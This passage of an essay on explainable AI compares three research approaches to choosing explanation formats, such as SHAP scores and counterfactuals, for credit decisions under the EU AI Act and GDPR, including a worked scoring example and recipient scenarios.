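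Organisations in the European Union face similar uncertainty. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, complained that the AI Act requires systems to be "sufficiently" transparent without making clear what is sufficient. They hoped technical standards would supply the details, and proposed that these recommend particular methods for particular uses. In their view, unclear rules hold back innovation more than regulation itself does.

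### Few methods are tested on people

A regulator that wanted to recommend one format would have little evidence to cite. Only 7% of papers that propose a way of generating counterfactuals include any evaluation with users, according to Delaney and others (2023), cited by Röber and colleagues. If the same share applied to the more than 350 algorithms that Upadhyay and colleagues counted, researchers would have evaluated about 25 of them with users. The 7% includes studies that never compared counterfactuals with feature-importance scores. Röber and colleagues add that hardly any of the evaluations draw on the social sciences.

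One reason is that researchers have mostly served other technical people. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, observe that research on explainable AI focuses on helping data scientists and developers debug and improve models, although people without technical knowledge are the largest group of users. They quote the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's complaint that the field has "a surfeit of hammers, and no agreed-upon nails". *Position* (2026) called on researchers to put foundations ahead of ad hoc methods.

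Tests on people are also harder to design than tests on data. A researcher can check thousands of counterfactuals overnight by running them through a model. To learn whether a letter explaining the decision helps a refused applicant, the researcher has to recruit participants, decide what counts as help and, ideally, follow them until they reapply.

### Technical measures and legal goals

Researchers therefore usually judge explanations by properties they can define without considering who will receive the explanation. Fresz and colleagues list 12 such properties from an earlier review, including correctness (whether the explanation matches the model), completeness, compactness and continuity (whether a small change in the case changes the explanation only slightly). But they report no consensus on how to measure these properties, and note that different measures of the same property can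 contradict each other.

An explanation can also do well on these properties and still fail its recipient. For example, if an applicant's file wrongly includes someone else's missed payment, the explanation "with no debt, you would have received the loan" is correct and compact but gives no hint of the mistake. No measure of how well the explanation fits the model would reveal this failure.

The law gives people explanations so that they can use them, for example to contest a decision. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, note that computer scientists often use "explanation" to mean a technical account of an algorithm, while lawyers mean a tool for holding organisations accountable, keeping humans in control and protecting rights. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*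 (2025) likewise finds that the two professions both call for explainable AI but sometimes conflict over how it should help users act.

Fresz and colleagues discuss a related distinction between explaining a model and disclosing it. Whoever produces an explanation chooses what to include and how to simplify it, and can use that freedom to mislead. Some legal scholars therefore think that only disclosure of the model permits proper scrutiny. A computer scientist who offers them a more accurate SHAP estimate has improved the explanation but still hasn't disclosed the model.

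Lawyers who have examined the computer scientists' explanations have not identified a best method. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers used a questionnaire and interviews to ask legal scholars about explanations produced by current methods. The scholars found problems with how understandable the explanations were, what information they contained and how well they would help people exercise their rights. The researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. They also point out that the organisation and the person it decides about may want different things from an explanation, so a method that suits one may not suit the other.

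### Deriving the format from the law

Fresz and colleagues tried to close the gap by starting from the law. For each of several legal fields, they identified what an explanation has to do and who receives it. They then worked out which properties this requires, using the 12 technical ones and five of their own, such as whether people can object to a decision and whether an organisation can store the explanation as evidence. They recommended a type of explanation based on the required properties.

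Fresz and colleagues first consider a company director who relies on a model's advice. Under a 2011 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, directors who lack expertise may rely on an outside adviser only if they check that the advice is plausible. Fresz and colleagues argue that the same applies to a model's advice. Because the director has to notice wrong assumptions, missing information and contradictions, the researchers recommend feature-importance scores, preferably from a method with some formal guarantees, such as SHAP.

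Fresz and colleagues recommend giving people subject to a decision both counterfactuals and feature-importance scores. The explanation has to help these people object and show them how they could get a different result. Fresz and colleagues think a counterfactual alone may not be enough because it explains very little of how the model reached its answer. They cite a 2023 opinion by an adviser to the CJEU, who thought organisations should generally disclose the factors they considered and the aggregate weights of those factors.

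That recommendation has held up fairly well. The CJEU is open to what-if statements and the German court is interested in weights, so sending both formats is a reasonable way to prepare for either court, although neither has required both.

Most methods can't guarantee that an explanation is correct, so Fresz and colleagues suggest using several and treating agreement between them as a substitute for that guarantee. They concede that agreement doesn't prove the explanations correct and that there is no established way to resolve a disagreement. Comparing two estimates of the same quantity, such as two runs of SHAP with the same baseline, can expose errors, but comparing a counterfactual with a list of scores is less informative because both can be correct while pointing to different features.

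### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues went further and gave each method a number. They took ten widely used methods, each cited in at least ten of 30 recent surveys, and graded them from 1 to 5 on seven properties. A lawyer on the team then decided which properties each part of the AI Act requires. For each method a and legal provision r, the compliance score is

S(a, r) = average over the required categories of [ Σ λ × grade / Σ λ ]

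The categories are faithfulness to the model, robustness and complexity. The weight λ is 1 for a legally mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferred one and 0.5 for a partly required one. The published results are consistent with dividing each grade by five, so a method still earns 0.2 for a property it does not exhibit. A method scores zero overall if it explains single cases when the law requires an explanation of the whole system, or vice versa.

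The table shows the formula applied to Article 86, the AI Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision. The second column shows how much each property contributes to the overall score. DiCE is a program that generates varied counterfactuals.

| Property | Share of overall score | SHAP | LIME | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only features that influenced the output | 17% | 5 | 2 | 5 |
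| Leaves out no feature that did | 17% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Gives similar explanations for similar cases | 22% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Is hard to manipulate | 11% | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Names few features | 33% | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Overall score | | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

DiCE's average grade for faithfulness is 4, which converts to a score of 0.8. Its robustness grade is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) / 1.5 = 2, which converts to 0.4, and its complexity score is 0.8. The three scores average 0.67.

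These numbers rank individual programs, so they provide little evidence about which format the law favours, though a practitioner might take them to show that feature-importance scores are better. SHAP and LIME both produce feature-importance scores, yet the gap between them is three times the gap between SHAP and DiCE, which produces counterfactuals.

The grades are also ordinal. A 5 is better than a 4 and a 4 is better than a 3, but averaging assumes the two steps are equal, which nobody has established. With these weights, SHAP stays ahead of DiCE however one spaces the five grades. The spacing could change second place, which Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, holds with a score of 0.68. DiCE would overtake Anchors if the step from 3 to 4 were more than one and a half times as large as the step from 4 to 5.

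The grades themselves are a bigger weakness. DiCE gets the lowest grade for stability because it starts from random points and can return different counterfactuals on each run. The random starts are a property of DiCE, and a lender with a simple enough model could use a search that always returns the same answer. If such a search were graded 4 for stability, its overall score would be 0.80, the same as SHAP's. SHAP's 4 for stability is based on the argument that its scores are usually stable for a fixed model and input, which is easier to achieve than similar explanations for similar people. SHAP's two 5s apply only to exact values, and lenders with complex models often have to use estimates.

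SHAP's rating of 5 for including only influential features also depends on whether the explanation is of the score or the decision. In Fernández-Loría and colleagues' abstract example, SHAP gave the greatest weight to a feature that influenced the score but could never change the decision. Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision.

Sovrano and colleagues set the grades without an experiment. They asked ChatGPT for first estimates, then changed every one after reviewing the literature. They raised or lowered all the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings did not depend on them, but they did not vary the grades in the same way. They say the scores are meaningful only in comparison with the other methods in the study and do not prove compliance, and they want experts to test them in real deployments.

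The exercise can help a technical team draw up a shortlist. It also makes the team's assumptions visible, so a lawyer who disagrees with a weight can change it. But the exercise gives a lender no good reason to leave out counterfactuals. Sovrano and colleagues themselves suggest adding them to SHAP or a similar method when recipients need something simple.

### Starting from the recipient's goal

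Jin and colleagues consulted laypeople instead of statutes. They first searched the technical literature for forms of explanation that require no knowledge of machine learning and found 12, including feature importance, counterfactual examples, similar cases and decision rules. They put each form on a card, with versions for four tasks in health, safety, finance and education. In interviews, 32 laypeople selected and sorted the cards, and the researchers used the results to describe each form's strengths, weaknesses and suitable goals.

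Jin and colleagues match feature importance to verifying a decision. People found it simple, but it can create an illusion of causality and confirm what they already believe. Counterfactual examples suit people who want to improve an outcome or understand what separates two similar cases, though they can be hard to understand. Jin and colleagues suggest letting users choose which outcome to compare against and set their own limits on what may change.

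This comes closest to the question practitioners ask, because it links each format to something a recipient wants to do. But the evidence is thin, because the study's participants only said which cards they would use and why, and their answers cannot show whether the cards would have helped them. In the internship experiments, most participants preferred formats that did not get them an internship any sooner.

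Jin and colleagues argue that a single mapping from users' needs to types of explanation may not fit complex real situations, so they would not want a lender to use their list as a rule. They offer the cards as material for trying out cheap prototypes with the people concerned. A lender could do that with a few dozen refused applicants, but a small employer that rejects ten people a year probably could not.

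### A borrower, a mistake and an audit

The table shows what each approach would recommend for three recipients. "Effect charts" plot how a model's output changes as one or two features change.

| Recipient | Fresz and colleagues | Sovrano and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused borrower who wants to reapply | Counterfactuals and feature importance | SHAP ranked first | Counterfactuals or effect charts |
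| Person contesting an error | Counterfactuals and feature importance, with a way to object | SHAP ranked first | Feature importance, or similar and typical cases |
| Auditor | Global explanations or an interpretable model | SHAP ranked first, counterfactuals excluded | Effect charts or typical cases |

The scoring system is the exception in the borrower's case. None of its properties measures whether a person could act on the explanation, so a counterfactual doesn't score higher for giving a target. The system may also rely on the wrong provision, since Górski concludes that Article 86 doesn't cover credit scoring.

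Jin and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual might show only features the user can control. This would help someone who wants to reapply, but Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's 65-year-old would not see the main reason for the refusal.

The criteria conflict directly when a person is contesting an error. Suppose again that the missed payment on the applicant's file belongs to someone else, and that the lender uses a hundred features. Fresz and colleagues want the explanation to be as complete as the recipient can manage, which makes it more likely to mention the payment. Sovrano and colleagues do not count completeness as a requirement of Article 86 and reward explanations that name few features. The two groups are interpreting different laws, but the lender may send the applicant only one letter to cover both.

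The most useful thing to show this person may be the input, one of Jin and colleagues' 12 forms, rather than either format. The input is the data the system received, so it would reveal the stranger's missed payment but not a flaw in the rule. None of the three approaches treats wrong data and a flawed rule as separate cases, although the two cases call for different information.

The three agree more about the auditor, for whom they all favour methods that describe a system across many cases. Fresz and colleagues are the most cautious. They think explanations of single decisions can reveal defects but cannot show that there are none, and they allow that thorough testing and documentation might make explanation methods unnecessary. That fits Bordt and colleagues' advice that examiners who can run a system should test it directly.

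Sovrano and colleagues exclude counterfactuals here because each one explains a single case, but they accept SHAP because an auditor can summarise its scores across cases. An auditor can also summarise counterfactuals, as Fang and colleagues did with thousands of mortgages. Jin and colleagues' recommendation for auditors also applies only loosely, because they chose their forms of explanation for people without technical knowledge.

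A lender that combined all this advice would probably send a rejected applicant feature-importance scores, a counterfactual and a copy of the data. It would still have to choose the baseline, the scales for measuring distance and the number of features to mention, and none of the three approaches includes a rule for those choices.
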